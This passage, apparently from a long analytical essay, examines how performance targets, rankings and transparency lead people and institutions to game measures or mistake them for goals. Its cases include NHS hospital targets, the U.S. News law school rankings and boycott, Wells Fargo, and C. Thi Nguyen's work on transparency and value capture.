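The scandal at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, is a much more serious example of the harm targets can do. Edwards and Black (2023), in *Targets*, summarise the public inquiry, which reported in 2013. The hospital wanted to become a "foundation trust", a status that brought more independence, and concentrated on its finances and the short-term requirements for qualifying. Staffing fell to unsafe levels, managers neglected quality and safety, and patients suffered serious harm. Edwards and Black write that the hospital had become so fixated on its financial targets that it no longer noticed the consequences.

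If that description is right, Mid Staffordshire went beyond gaming. A manager who keeps patients in ambulances knows that they are still waiting, but one who no longer notices that patients are suffering has reached the seventh step of the chain, at which the institution's aims themselves have changed. An inquiry into one disaster can't show how often targets cause them, though, and many other English hospitals faced strong pressure to meet targets without a comparable collapse. The targets at Mid Staffordshire were also largely financial, so the scandal doesn't show that limits on waiting times are harmful, nor do shorter waits show that financial targets are safe.

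According to LSE's accounts of Bevan's research, strong incentives can work where a target accurately measures something important, but they become risky where it is only a proxy. This agrees with the multitask model but is hard to apply. One of the accounts lists ambulance response times as a measure that managers can't easily manipulate, even though a third of ambulance services had apparently altered theirs. It also lists school league tables. Researchers found that exam grades at 16 got worse in Wales, which did not publish such tables, compared with England. But schools work to improve the grades that league tables report, so only a separate test could show whether English pupils had learned more.

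English hospitals still respond to thresholds. A standard introduced in 2012 required that at least 92% of patients waiting for treatment had waited less than 18 weeks. Edwards and Black discuss a study of the years 2015 to 2020, which found a cluster of hospital trusts right at the threshold and evidence that some patients were given priority because of the target rather than medical need. A patient who has waited 40 weeks affects the percentage no more than one who has waited 19.

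### Making measures harder to game

Bevan and Hood didn't want to abolish targets. They thought the alternatives had serious problems too, and proposed ways to make gaming harder.

One proposed remedy was to make the measures less predictable. Drivers may know where speed cameras are, but not which ones are working or what speed will trigger them. Health officials could publish their methods in advance and the details only afterwards, so that a hospital couldn't bring in extra staff for the one week that counted. Unpredictable school tests would work in the same way. But in a 2020 passage quoted by the Nonpartisan Education Review, Koretz said there had been only a few serious attempts to redesign tests to limit score inflation, and that these had not affected practice.

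Another proposal was for independent auditors to check the data. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 NHS trusts. It found errors in at least one waiting-time indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. But such checks were only occasional. Bevan and Hood describe an "audit hole" in a health service otherwise full of inspectors. They suggest this may have suited ministers, who had promised shorter waits and had little to gain from discovering that some of the improvement was false.

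Bevan and Hood also wanted inspectors to make random visits and talk to people. Inspectors of American and Australian nursing homes rarely leave without a useful tip from a member of staff. Staff at Bristol were distressed by what was happening, and a visitor might have learned about the deaths before a statistician could have been sure of them. But when Bevan and Hood were writing, the NHS was moving towards self-assessment and remote monitoring, and a regulator with no physical presence in hospitals had taken over auditing its data.

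Better statistics can't replace such visits, because people adapt to the statistics. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Later analysis of death records showed that routine monitoring could have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. Bevan and Hood argue that, if he had known the threshold for an investigation, he would probably have stayed below it.

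Publishing more sensitive measures also has risks. About 2% of heart surgery patients die, so a surgeon who operates on 100 people in a year would expect two deaths, and a third would raise her death rate by half. After death rates became public, some surgeons reportedly became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain. Adjusting the figures for risk helps but can't remove the effect of chance on such small numbers.

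Edwards and Black recommend using several measures to understand a hospital, as long as officials don't turn each one into a target. They also argue that it matters how overseers use the figures. In the 1990s New York's police department introduced Compstat, a system for holding local commanders to account for crime. Jack Maple, who designed it, was more likely to dismiss a commander for not understanding crime in his district than for failing to reduce the headline numbers. After Maple left, the department demanded more police activity so that the mayor could announce increases, and officers gamed the activity figures.

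This account may be too kind to Maple, since Edwards and Black cite his own book for it. It also describes a demanding form of accountability. Maple could question commanders closely because he knew policing, whereas a mayor, a parent or a newspaper reader usually has only the figures.

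## 2007 to 2022: rankings, and experiments on taking the measure for the goal

U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. It can't close a school, cut its budget or dismiss its dean, so the ranking is a good test of whether publicity can change an institution's aims without formal sanctions. Nguyen argues that publicity can do harm by itself, because constant scrutiny is an intrusion.

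Readers of a published rating who can take their money or talent elsewhere impose consequences even when the publisher doesn't. Law students can do this by choosing a higher-ranked school. Patients can't choose a faster ambulance service, which may be why England's ambulance services improved only after the government attached consequences to a published target. Whether readers can go elsewhere probably matters for any published rating, including recent public ratings of AI developers.

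### What the ranking did to law schools

In a 2007 article, the sociologists Espeland and Sauder named two mechanisms by which a ranking changes the schools it describes. Their later *Engines of Anxiety* drew on observation and more than 200 interviews with law students, deans and other administrators.

The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that comes true because people act on it. Merton, who coined the term, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Suppose U.S. News ranks one law school 20th and an equally good one 25th. Applicants with high test scores choose the higher-ranked school, so its average test score rises. The university's president gives it more money because it seems to be doing well. The lawyers and academics who fill in the magazine's reputation surveys know little about most schools,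 so they may rely on last year's ranking. Those surveys made up 40% of a school's score in 2022, according to The New Republic's *Yale Law School’s Revolt of the Elites*.

How long a lucky result lasts depends on the strength of this feedback. If each point of lead this year produces *r* points of lead next year, a chance lead of 4 points becomes 4 × *r*ⁿ points after *n* years. If *r* is 0.5, a quarter of a point remains after four years. If *r* is 1, the lead stays at 4 points, and if *r* is above 1, it grows.

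The Volokh Conspiracy's *The US News T14 Is Dead* (2026) reports that the same 14 schools filled the top 14 places in the ranking from 1990 to 2022, with three tiny exceptions. We would expect this stability if *r* were close to 1, but also if those 14 schools were simply the best throughout, so it can't by itself establish that the ranking was a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Commensuration, the second mechanism, means turning different qualities into quantities on a common scale. A law school that trains lawyers for small towns may rank 90th and one that trains future professors 10th, and a reader can compare them by rank without knowing that they have different aims.

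A common scale also makes small differences look important. Lat reports in *Stanford Ends Yale’s Reign As The #1 Law School* that 98.4% of Stanford's 199 graduates in 2024 went into full-time, long-term work or further study, compared with 96.2% of Yale's 215. The two rates would have been nearly equal if about five more Yale graduates had found jobs. The gap still helped put Stanford alone in first place in 2026. Yale had been first or tied for first in every previous ranking since 1990.

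Espeland and Sauder found that schools changed their budgets, their admissions and the work of their staff. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. They also spent heavily on brochures for the people who filled in the reputation surveys.

The ranking used each school's median test score, the score of its middle student. If the median is 160, replacing a student who scored 159 with one who scored 161 may raise it, but replacing a student who scored 150 with one who scored 159 can't, even though that improves the class's scores more. For years U.S. News counted only full-time students' scores, so some schools moved low-scoring students to part-time programmes. Careers staff who might have been advising students spent their time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had jobs.

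Until 2023 the formula also gave schools credit for spending per student. This gave law schools a reason to spend more, whereas the overhead ratio pushed charities to spend too little on themselves. A law school that cut its costs and lowered its fees would have lost points. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, schools could also easily manipulate the figure, because they didn't have to report it to the American Bar Association, which accredits them.

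### From a constraint to an aim

None of these changes proves that a school's aims have changed. A dean may treat the ranking as a constraint, like a tight budget, and still believe that scholarship money should go to poorer students. The ranking becomes an aim when the school would choose a higher rank over better legal education even if a lower rank would do it no serious harm.

Many deans clearly still knew the difference between the measure and the goal. One dean in the book compared the rankings to a cockroach infestation, and another hoped that al-Qaeda would attack U.S. News. But they had practical reasons to comply. In an interview quoted by Above the Law (2016), Espeland and Sauder said that deans and administrators had lost their jobs over disappointing rankings.

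Students were more likely to accept the rankings as a measure of quality. According to the book's publisher, applicants relied heavily on rankings and came to see them as an expression of their own abilities. Lat, a legal journalist, recalls that about 30 years ago he chose the highest-ranked law school that admitted him. That isn't necessarily surrogation, since a high rank may have been a sensible guide to his job prospects. But an applicant who has only ever judged law schools by their rank may later teach at one or run one.

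This suggests that an institution's aims can change without anyone changing their mind. For example, a dean who resents the ranking might write "reach the top 50" into the school's strategic plan because her university's president expects it. Her successor inherits the plan, hires people to meet the target and judges them by it. After 15 years, nobody may remember that the target was a concession. Nguyen has since made a broader argument about this kind of shift in values, which he calls "value capture".

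In a 2009 article, Sauder and Espeland argued that law schools find it hard to keep rankings separate from their real work. A school may satisfy an auditor by hiring someone to file forms, but that won't keep a ranking from affecting its work, because its own students, graduates and trustees read the ranking and ask about it.

The interviews are strong evidence of what administrators did and how they explained it, but weaker evidence of how much the ranking caused. A dean has reason to blame U.S. News for decisions she would have made anyway, and U.S. News ranked almost every accredited law school, so there was no good comparison group. Sauder and Espeland partly addressed this in a 2006 article that compared law schools with business schools. Several publications ranked business schools by different methods, which they thought reduced the influence of any one ranking. A business school that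 drops in one list can cite another. But law schools and business schools also differ in many other ways.

### The schools that withdrew

In November 2022, the law schools at Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop taking part in the U.S. News rankings. Harvard's law dean, John Manning, said it had become impossible to reconcile the school's principles with the ranking's method and incentives (Fortune, 2022). Eric Gertler, the head of U.S. News, replied that law schools must be "held accountable for the education they will provide".

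Other schools followed. According to 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*, they complained that the formula ignored diversity, penalised schools whose graduates took public-interest jobs or further degrees, and encouraged schools to award aid by test score. TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* counted 42 of nearly 200 schools in the boycott by February 2023. A dean told The Harvard Crimson that the schools had not coordinated the boycott.

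Motives are hard to judge. A commentator quoted by TaxProf Blog (2022) thought Yale and Harvard were preparing for a legal ban on affirmative action, which would make a wider range of applicants more valuable to them. The New Republic argued that meeting Yale's objections would in practice raise the standing of Yale and other elite schools. If Yale was aiming for that, it has not gone well, because Yale dropped to joint second in 2026.

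The boycott also shows that a measure is easier to resist for schools with secure reputations. The first schools to leave were all in the top 14, and their reputations didn't depend on the ranking. According to a New York Times headline from the time, other schools said they couldn't risk leaving. They were in the same position as a charity that wants to report its true overhead when its rivals don't.

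The schools withheld some of their data, but U.S. News kept ranking them. The boycott did lead it to change its formula. The new one, announced in January 2023, relied more on figures U.S. News could get elsewhere. It also met some of the schools' objections by dropping spending per student and counting further study as equivalent to a job. Employment and bar exam results now make up 58% of the score.

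The boycotting schools' rankings changed little at first. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) shows Stanford and Yale tied for first in each of the next three editions, while Berkeley fell from 10th to 13th. In 2026 Berkeley fell to 16th and Georgetown to 18th. According to Realtid's *Yale petas från förstaplatsen*, a Swedish report based on Reuters, Berkeley's dean blamed changes to the formula and denied that the school had got worse.

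He may well be right, because changing the formula moved many schools at once. Texas A&M went from 46th in 2022 to 29th in 2023, and no law school improves that much in a year. The jump could help test the self-fulfilling prophecy. If the prophecy is strong, schools that the new formula lifted should then attract better students and more money, and keep rising on measures that the formula doesn't include. Texas A&M rose again, to 22nd by 2025, but it had already been climbing before the change, from 60th in 2020.

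The new formula is closer to something students care about, since a graduate who can't pass the bar exam can't practise law. Schools also can't easily fake bar results. But a school that wants a higher rank still has a reason to reject applicants who might fail, even if it could teach them more than it teaches the students it admits. Lat mentions research suggesting that students now give less weight to the ranking and more to cost. If so, deans will have less reason to pursue a higher rank.

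### Counting convictions

Governments can also respond to a published rating. Since 2001 the US State Department has published a yearly report that sorts countries into tiers by their efforts against human trafficking. The report relies heavily on counts of prosecutions and convictions. In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry argued that this favours policing over other remedies, such as reducing the poverty that makes people vulnerable to traffickers.

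Suppose a country has 1,000 traffickers and convicts 5% of them each year, or 50. It can spend more on policing, which doubles the conviction rate and produces 100 convictions. Or it can spend the same money on poor families, so that 400 traffickers give up because they find fewer victims. At the old conviction rate, the country then convicts 30. An outsider who sees only convictions would conclude that the first policy worked and the second failed. If the new policing deterred fewer than 400 traffickers, the outsider would have ranked the two policies in the wrong order.

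The State Department counts convictions partly because traffickers hide their victims, so nobody has reliable figures on how many victims there are. Some officials also take bribes from traffickers, and their government could present almost any welfare programme as an effort against trafficking. Convictions are harder to fake and show some willingness to act. Counting them is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a government is doing anything, but a poor way to judge which policy works best.

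American law allows the United States to withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier, so publicity isn't the only pressure on them. Merry's case is also about what officials do, which may differ from what they believe. A minister who funds police raids to avoid a bad tier may know that poverty is the larger problem.

### How experiments detect surrogation

In all these cases, gaming and surrogation could have led to the same decisions. Accounting researchers tried to separate the two with experiments in which participants acted as managers of a firm that had a strategy and a way of measuring it.

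An invented example shows what such an experiment needs. A hotel's strategy is to please its guests, and it measures their satisfaction with a survey. A manager can pay for one of two projects, and she has both the survey results and equally reliable interviews with guests.

| Project | Gain predicted by the survey | Gain predicted by the interviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lobby | 8 | 2 | 5 |
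| Quieter rooms | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Someone who wants to please the guests should choose quieter rooms. If she gives the survey a weight of *w* and the interviews 1 − *w*, the lobby is worth 2 + 6*w* to her and the rooms 9 − 4*w*. She prefers the lobby only if *w* is more than 0.7, and the evidence justifies only 0.5.

If her bonus depends on the survey, we learn little from her choosing the lobby, because she may just want the bonus. So the experimenter needs a decision that doesn't affect her pay. Suppose people were randomly assigned to earn bonuses on the survey or not. If those who previously earned bonuses still choose the lobby more often than those who didn't, the bonuses have probably changed how they think about the survey.

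In two experiments reported in *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found that managers whose pay depended on a measure tended to use it as a substitute for the strategy it represented. The tendency was weaker when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategic aim.

A plausible explanation is that people easily mistake a single number for the goal, but when several measures give different results, they remember that each is only partial. The result doesn't contradict Ridgway's objection to multiple measures, because that objection was about measures of different aims, while the 2012 experiments used several measures of one aim.

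Even so, using several measures does not fully solve the problem. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues describe a stock-picking experiment in which participants had goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were difficult, participants sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. People may still put most of their effort into whichever measure is easiest to raise.

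In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation. A manager who has argued for pleasing guests over cutting prices has already thought about what pleasing guests means, so she is more likely to notice when the survey fails to measure it.

That finding is discouraging for institutions that answer to outsiders. Teachers don't usually choose the aims behind a state test, and hospital staff didn't choose the government's priorities. An overseer could let them help choose the aims, but would give up some control. The institution might then choose aims that are easy to achieve, as charities can when they select their own outcomes for Charity Navigator.

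### When nobody is paid for the measure

*Surrogation*, a later paper on measurement and cognitive effort, supports Ridgway's suspicion about measures meant only to inform. It found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, or take the measure for the goal, even when no pay depended on it. Tying pay to the measure makes the problem worse.

The paper also supports an explanation based on mental effort. "Pleasing guests" is a vaguer goal than a survey score of 7.9. To avoid surrogation, a manager has to keep the vague goal in mind and remember how the score can mislead, which takes more thought than treating the score as the goal. If this is right, surrogation can happen without greed or pressure, and it should be more common among people who are tired or busy.

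People can also neglect part of a goal because someone has told them to focus on another part. Ordóñez and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Staw and Boettger, who asked students to proofread a paragraph for a business school's brochure. The paragraph contained grammatical mistakes and blatant errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students told to correct only one. The second group may not have noticed the other errors, or may have decided that fixing them wasn't their job. Neither is quite surrogation, because a student who left a false statement in the brochure may not have believed that only grammar mattered.

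### Wells Fargo

Before 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo told investors that its strategy was to build lasting relationships with customers. It measured this by the average number of its products each household held, known as cross-selling, and aimed for eight. Branch staff had sales quotas and could lose their jobs for missing them. Many opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such accounts in the previous five years.

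Gaming is usually a better description of what branch staff did than surrogation, the term writers on management often use for the case. Some staff used invented email addresses to enrol customers in online banking without the customers' knowledge, and they must have known that this created no relationship. Ordóñez and colleagues give a similar example from the retailer Sears in the early 1990s. Staff in its car repair shops had a quota of $147 in sales an hour and did unnecessary repairs to meet it, though a mechanic knows that replacing a working part isn't a good repair.

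Executives are harder to judge. Suppose one customer has three accounts and uses all of them, while another has eight and uses three. The second relationship is far deeper by the bank's measure. An executive who believed that had confused the measure with the goal, but one who knew that five of the accounts were unused, and said nothing because investors liked the figure, had not confused the two.

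Concealment suggests gaming rather than surrogation, since people rarely hide what they think is good work. Executives' reactions to other figures could also help distinguish the two. An obvious check is the number of accounts that customers actually use. An executive who wanted strong relationships would ask for that number, worry when it diverged from cross-selling, and trust it more. One who had fallen into surrogation might dismiss it as irrelevant, while one who was gaming cross-selling would understand it at once and prefer that nobody else saw it.

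The most direct way to test whether people have taken a measure for the goal or are only gaming it would be to remove the reward and see whether they still pursue the measure. Wells Fargo abolished its sales goals for branch staff in October 2016, and new accounts fell sharply. This fits gaming, because staff who believed in cross-selling for its own sake would have carried on. But the scandal was also driving customers away, so we can't infer from the fall how many staff had believed in it.

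### From the laboratory to institutions

Unlike the law school interviews, the laboratory experiments let researchers control who gets which kind of pay, so a difference between groups is unlikely to come from the people in them. But the participants manage a fictional firm for only a short time. They have no colleagues, no patients and no career to protect, and they learn the strategy and the measure on the same day.

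These differences could make surrogation weaker or stronger in real institutions. A nurse sees patients every shift, which should remind her that a waiting time isn't the same as care. But she may work under the same target for 20 years, while her managers discuss it every week and hire people who are good at meeting it. Experimental participants have much less time to absorb a measure. Organisational culture may matter too. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) studied culture alongside pay, as an informal way of controlling what staff do.

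An institution can also pursue a measure when nobody in it has mistaken the measure for the goal, because the budget, the promotion rules and the strategic plan all refer to the measure and no single person can change them. A law school may try to raise its ranking every year even if all its staff despise the ranking. Experiments on individual judgement can't detect this kind of substitution, and preventing surrogation in every individual wouldn't end it.

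A field experiment could come closer. A government could choose some job centres at random, publish their interview counts for two years without attaching any reward, and then stop collecting the counts. If staff hurried their interviews while the counts were public and kept hurrying after collection stopped, placing fewer people as a result, that would be much better evidence that publicity had changed their aims. If they went back to normal, it would have changed only their conduct.

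## 2002 to 2026: the argument that transparency weakens expert judgement

In 2002 the British philosopher Onora O'Neill gave the BBC's annual Reith Lectures, a series of radio talks, on trust. Politicians and campaigners were calling for more openness to cure public mistrust. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, replied that openness can make people less honest. A head teacher who knows that a reference will become public may write one too bland to help the next employer, and an official may play down awkward facts in a public report. She thought that deception damages trust but that secrecy is often compatible with it, as when patients used to tell their doctors things in confidence.

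O'Neill also complained that British hospitals, schools and universities had to meet targets in the public's name but in practice answered to regulators, government departments and funders. Most of the indicators were easy to measure and control. If one exam board offers an easier exam in a subject, a school has a reason to choose that exam even if the syllabus is worse. She later gave a talk on the pitfalls of using pupils' results to reward and punish their teachers (O'Neill, 2005).

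Her evidence that the new controls damaged trust is weak. She observes that reports of mistrust grew in the same years as the controls. But she also argues that such reports are poor evidence, because people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want operations and get cross when hospitals delay them. If she is right, the polls can't show that trust fell, let alone that accountability caused the fall. Her point about exam boards doesn't depend on polls, though, and it fits the later evidence from school tests and hospital targets.

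### Nguyen's argument, step by step

Nguyen thinks O'Neill was right but underestimated the harm. His 2022 paper concentrates on public transparency, his short name for opening expert work to assessment by non-experts. (Expert transparency opens it to other experts in the same field.) The argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency demands that experts justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts can't grasp many of the reasons on which experts actually act.
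3. Experts therefore come under pressure to justify themselves in terms that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what experts do and say.

Suppose a children's hospital has to justify to the public which babies its emergency doctors admit. An experienced doctor sees a baby whose temperature is normal but who looks unwell to her. She is responding to his skin tone, his movements and how he meets her eye, but couldn't write a rule that would lead anyone else to the same conclusion. A member of the public who reads "looked unwell" in the notes can't tell whether she was using her skill, being overcautious or doing the parents a favour. So the hospital tells its doctors to admit babies with a temperature of 38°C or more, because anyone can check whether they followed that rule.

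Most of the argument rests on the second step, and Nguyen gives two reasons for it. Some expert reasoning is explicit but takes training to assess, such as a statistician's reasons for thinking that a researcher has searched the data for a significant result. Other reasoning is tacit, like the doctor's. Nguyen draws on Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who argued that people follow explicit rules as beginners and move beyond them as they gain experience. Nguyen concludes that overseers who accept only reasons that people can put into words make experts reason like beginners.

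But the doctor's reasons could be impossible to explain and also wrong. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about people with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. Later reviews have mostly supported his finding. Nguyen accepts that intuition can hide bias, and gives the example of philosophy departments that hired people who seemed "good at philosophy" and so kept the profession dominated by white men. A public rule therefore weakens an expert's decisions only where her own judgement is better than the rule. Nguyen doesn't show how often that is the case, and it probably varies a great deal between fields.

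### Four degrees of intrusion

Nguyen describes four ways experts may respond to the pressure, listed here for the doctor from least to most intrusive.

| Degree | What the doctor does | The baby who looks ill but has no fever |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Follows her own judgement and invents a public reason | She admits him and records a temperature of 38.1°C |
| Limitation | Acts only where she has a genuine public reason, but uses her judgement within that limit | She sends him home, though she still decides which feverish babies need a bed most |
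| Incentivised guidance | Pursues the public criterion for a reward, and weighs the reward against other things she values | She admits him if she is worried enough to give up a bonus |
| Internalised guidance | Treats the public criterion as her main aim | She sends him home and believes she has done well |

Her response depends partly on how well her overseers can check what she tells them. She can invent a temperature if she types it in herself, but not if the thermometer sends its reading straight to the hospital's records, and in that case limitation replaces deception. Nguyen says that O'Neill considered only deception, and suspects that doctors in 2002 still had room to fudge their paperwork. The first claim is slightly unfair to O'Neill, who complained in her discussion of exam boards that indicators change what schools do.

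Deception is best for this baby, who gets a bed, but it has a drawback that Nguyen says little about. If doctors regularly invent fevers, the hospital can no longer tell from its own records how well the fever rule works, so it is less likely to discover that the rule is bad.

Incentivised guidance corresponds to the sixth step of the chain described at the start, in which people change their conduct, and internalised guidance to the seventh, in which they change their aims. Nguyen believes internalised guidance is common, and cites law school administrators, most of whom, he says, had made the rankings their primary goal within a decade. But incentives alone could explain much of what these administrators did, as they could for the deans who resented the rankings.

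### Judging results instead of reasons

The hospital could judge doctors by their results instead of asking them to justify each admission. Nguyen calls judging by results output transparency and asking for justifications deliberative transparency. He considers output transparency less intrusive because doctors may use whatever reasoning they like as long as they get good results.

Outsiders then need a way to recognise a good result. Some fields have what Nguyen calls a litmus test, a successful result that non-experts can recognise. For example, anyone can see that a bridge hasn't fallen down. In other fields, non-experts may choose a test that only looks reliable.

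Suppose three doctors each see 1,000 babies, of whom 20 are seriously ill.

| Doctor | Babies admitted | Seriously ill babies admitted | Share of admissions that were necessary | Seriously ill babies sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 19 | 19% | 1 |
| B | 16 | 14 | 88% | 6 |
| C | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0 |

An outsider might assume that a skilled doctor rarely admits a healthy baby, and so prefer B, who sends home six seriously ill babies. Nguyen argues that non-experts choose false tests like this one because they don't know enough to see what they are missing. In *On "Transparency is Surveillance"*, a short restatement of the paper, he admits that he relied for years on Charity Navigator's ratings, which rewarded low overhead, because he knew almost nothing about charities.

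Counting the sick babies each doctor sends home is a better test, and outsiders can understand it. But C, who admits everyone, is the best doctor on that test alone. To choose between A and C, somebody has to decide whether catching one more sick baby is worth 900 more admissions. Doctors can estimate the risks of a missed infection and of a hospital stay, but they don't know better than parents or taxpayers how much those risks matter compared with everything else.

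Nguyen thinks that experts often understand a field's values better than outsiders do, but he accepts that this isn't so when their job is to serve other people's values, as a doctor's often is. He makes a similar point about COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and recommends a sentence. Its developers had to choose between ideas of fairness, for example when deciding whether to use data on a defendant's social and economic status. Machine learning experts have no special knowledge of fairness, so Nguyen considers transparency particularly justified in this case.

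In fields such as art, ecology and education, he would let the public set a broad goal, such as "a good education", and trust experts to work out what it involves. This is reasonable up to a point, since an ecologist may see value in a wetland that visitors miss. But her expertise isn't enough to decide how much a government should spend on wetlands and how much on hospitals, and experts in every field have reason to think their own field deserves more. Outsiders therefore still need some way to set each field's budget, even if experts interpret the goal within it.

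### When the job changes to fit the test

An institution can also make an inaccurate test accurate by changing the work it measures. If the hospital keeps its fever rule for 20 years, trains new doctors in it and promotes those who apply it fastest, applying the rule becomes the job. Outsiders can then correctly identify the best doctors, but no doctor is left who would have noticed the baby without a fever.

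Nguyen calls this perhaps the worst case. His example is fitness. A coach can easily prove that her clients have lost weight, but it is much harder to prove that they are healthier. If people start to think of health as weight loss, the coach can show that she is an expert.

This kind of goal substitution is especially hard to detect because the measure now matches the official goal. An audit measure could reveal it, but only if someone remembered the original goal well enough to design one. For the hospital, that could mean following every baby for a month after the visit, regardless of temperature.

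### Reasons that only insiders feel

Nguyen's second argument concerns what he calls intimate reasons, which depend on shared experience, so only members of a group can fully understand them or feel their force. He describes a university that set up a support programme for LGBTQ+ students, who faced constant harassment, and staffed it with people from that community and their allies. The staff wanted spaces that only those students could enter. The administrators who had to approve the plan understood the reasons for it in a minimal sense, but gave more weight to the worry that it was discriminatory.

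If the university hired these staff for their experience, it seems perverse to ignore what it taught them. But the administrators also had a real reason, and strong feelings on one side don't settle the question. Other groups can make the same appeal to experience with less merit. Few people would let police officers accused of brutality investigate themselves, though the officers may be partly right if they say that only someone who has patrolled the streets can judge them.

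### Value capture

A simple measure can also take over someone's aims without transparency. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) opens with two of a relative's friends, who wore step-counting Fitbits on holiday in Europe. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps were more important.

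Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, occurs when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical, versions of them, and those versions come to dominate their reasoning. He thinks people are vulnerable to it because clear values are easier to think with and to defend to others. People then stop adjusting their values to their own experience and, in Nguyen's phrase, take them "off the rack". An abstract in Ohio State University's *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen* adds that such metrics usually serve some outside interest, such as a large institution's interest in managing people.

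Value capture overlaps with surrogation, but it can happen to people who still know that the measure isn't the goal. The couple with the Fitbits might have agreed that a holiday is about more than steps and still skipped the opera.

Value capture also doesn't require sanctions. One of Nguyen's examples is the h-index, the largest number h for which h of a scholar's articles have at least h citations each. It is 3 for a scholar whose articles have 200, 5, 3 and 1 citations, and also for one whose articles have 3, 3, 3 and 1. Google Scholar publishes the figure, and Nguyen says it seems to motivate many scholars even at universities that don't formally use it. This is only his impression, and scholars may reasonably expect a future employer to look them up.

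### Where *The Score* takes the argument

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why people accept other people's metrics so readily. He answers in an excerpt, *Objectivity Laundering*, that metrics often hide a choice. Somebody decides what counts as health or success, and then so much careful arithmetic follows that the result looks like a fact.

One way to do this is to hide the decision in a calculation. Nguyen takes an example from Porter, in which a 1948 cost-benefit analysis for the US National Park Service valued a visitor's enjoyment at 12.5 cents a day. At that price, a park with a million visitor-days a year provides $125,000 worth of recreation. At 50 cents it would provide $500,000, which could be enough to justify a new road.

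The discount rate, which sets how much less future money is worth than present money, matters in the same way. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 now and will return $1,100 in a year. At a rate of 5%, the return is worth about $1,048 today (1,100 ÷ 1.05), so the factory is a good investment, but at 20% the return is worth about $917 and the factory is a bad one. Nguyen says no rate is objectively correct.

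He is right that such numbers contain value judgements, which casual readers miss. But writing a judgement down also exposes it to determined readers. Anyone who thinks that 12.5 cents is too low can replace it and redo the calculation, much as critics of the Army Corps of Engineers challenged its assumptions.

The other method is to replace a complicated quality with a simpler one that people can measure objectively. Professional tasters score wines without food, because a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be dull with steak. Wines with high scores sell better, so many winemakers have turned to big, fruity wines that do well in these tastings. According to Nguyen, these wines seldom interact with food in interesting ways, and drinkers who grow up with them may never find out what they are missing. Changing tastes could also explain some of the shift, but the example shows how an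 industry could redesign its product to suit a test.

Nguyen also says that large-scale data works best for qualities that stay the same in different contexts, that people can count mechanically and that involve no value judgement. Antibiotics are a good subject because they act in much the same way in most bodies and a laboratory can check whether the bacteria have gone. These conditions are more useful to an overseer than the 2022 paper's general warning. At the children's hospital, whether a baby had a bacterial infection comes close to meeting all three, but whether it was worth admitting him depends on how people value the costs and risks.

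### Does discretion produce better results?

Nguyen relies on case studies, most of which show measures doing harm. The political scientist Dan Honig made a broader comparison in *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), using success ratings for more than 14,000 foreign aid projects run by nine agencies. Some agencies gave their field staff wide discretion, while others, including the American agency USAID, which had to satisfy a demanding Congress, relied more on targets and control from headquarters.

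Honig found that discretion helped most in unpredictable places and on projects whose results outsiders couldn't easily verify. For other projects, control from above could work as well or better. Headquarters can check how many kilometres of road a contractor has built, but it can't easily check whether a ministry has learned to manage its budget. It may instead ask how many officials attended a training course. Staff then have a reason to run courses, even if they can see that the real problem is a minister who ignores his officials.

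This is what we would expect if Nguyen is right about litmus tests. But nobody assigned discretion to the agencies at random, and the study covered only nine of them. The ratings also came largely from the agencies' own evaluation systems, and some evaluators may have been more generous than others. Honig partly avoided this problem by comparing each agency's ratings in more and less predictable settings, because an agency that overrates its projects probably does so everywhere.

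### Answering for reasons or for results

Laboratory experiments have had more mixed results. In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed studies in which people expected to have to justify their judgements to someone, and found that accountability didn't reliably improve their thinking. People who knew what their audience believed tended to move towards that view, and people who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had done.

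People thought most carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would be accountable to an audience whose views they didn't know. The audience was also well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how people reached a judgement than about the result.

An informed colleague who asks the doctor why she admitted a baby, without hinting at an answer, meets most of these conditions, but a newspaper known to be angry about wasted hospital beds doesn't. The review therefore supports Nguyen's preference for expert transparency. It fits less well with his claim that examining people's reasoning is more intrusive than examining their results, because having to explain her reasoning to a good listener may help the doctor reason better.

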